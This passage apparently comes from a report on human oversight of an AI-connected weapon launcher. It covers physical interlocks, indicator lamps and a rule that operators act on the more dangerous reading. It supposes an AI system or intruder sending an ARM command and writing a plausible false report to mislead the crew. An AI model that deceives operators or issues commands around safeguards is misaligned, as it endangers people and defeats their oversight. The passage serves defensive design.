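Like the other indicators, the separate lamp would miss a cracked barrier. It can also be out of date within seconds if the AI system or the intruder can send an ARM command. When people are in front of the launcher, something therefore has to block the command as well as protect the reading. Removing the plug blocks the command well, since no software can put the plug back.

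The operator also has to believe the lamp when it contradicts the report. The lamp may be dark while a well-written report says that the switch has a known fault and the barrier is closed. Students in Skitka's experiment followed an automated aid even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate, and a language model can give reasons as well as instructions. The employer should set a rule beforehand that operators act on the more dangerous reading, whatever explanation comes with the other.

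Under that rule, an intruder can no longer easily lure a crew towards a live launcher, but he can keep them away from a safe one for as long as he likes by making the display show ARMED. During maintenance this only causes delay. In combat it could put the weapon out of use, so a commander needs a way to have the barrier inspected without relying on the console.
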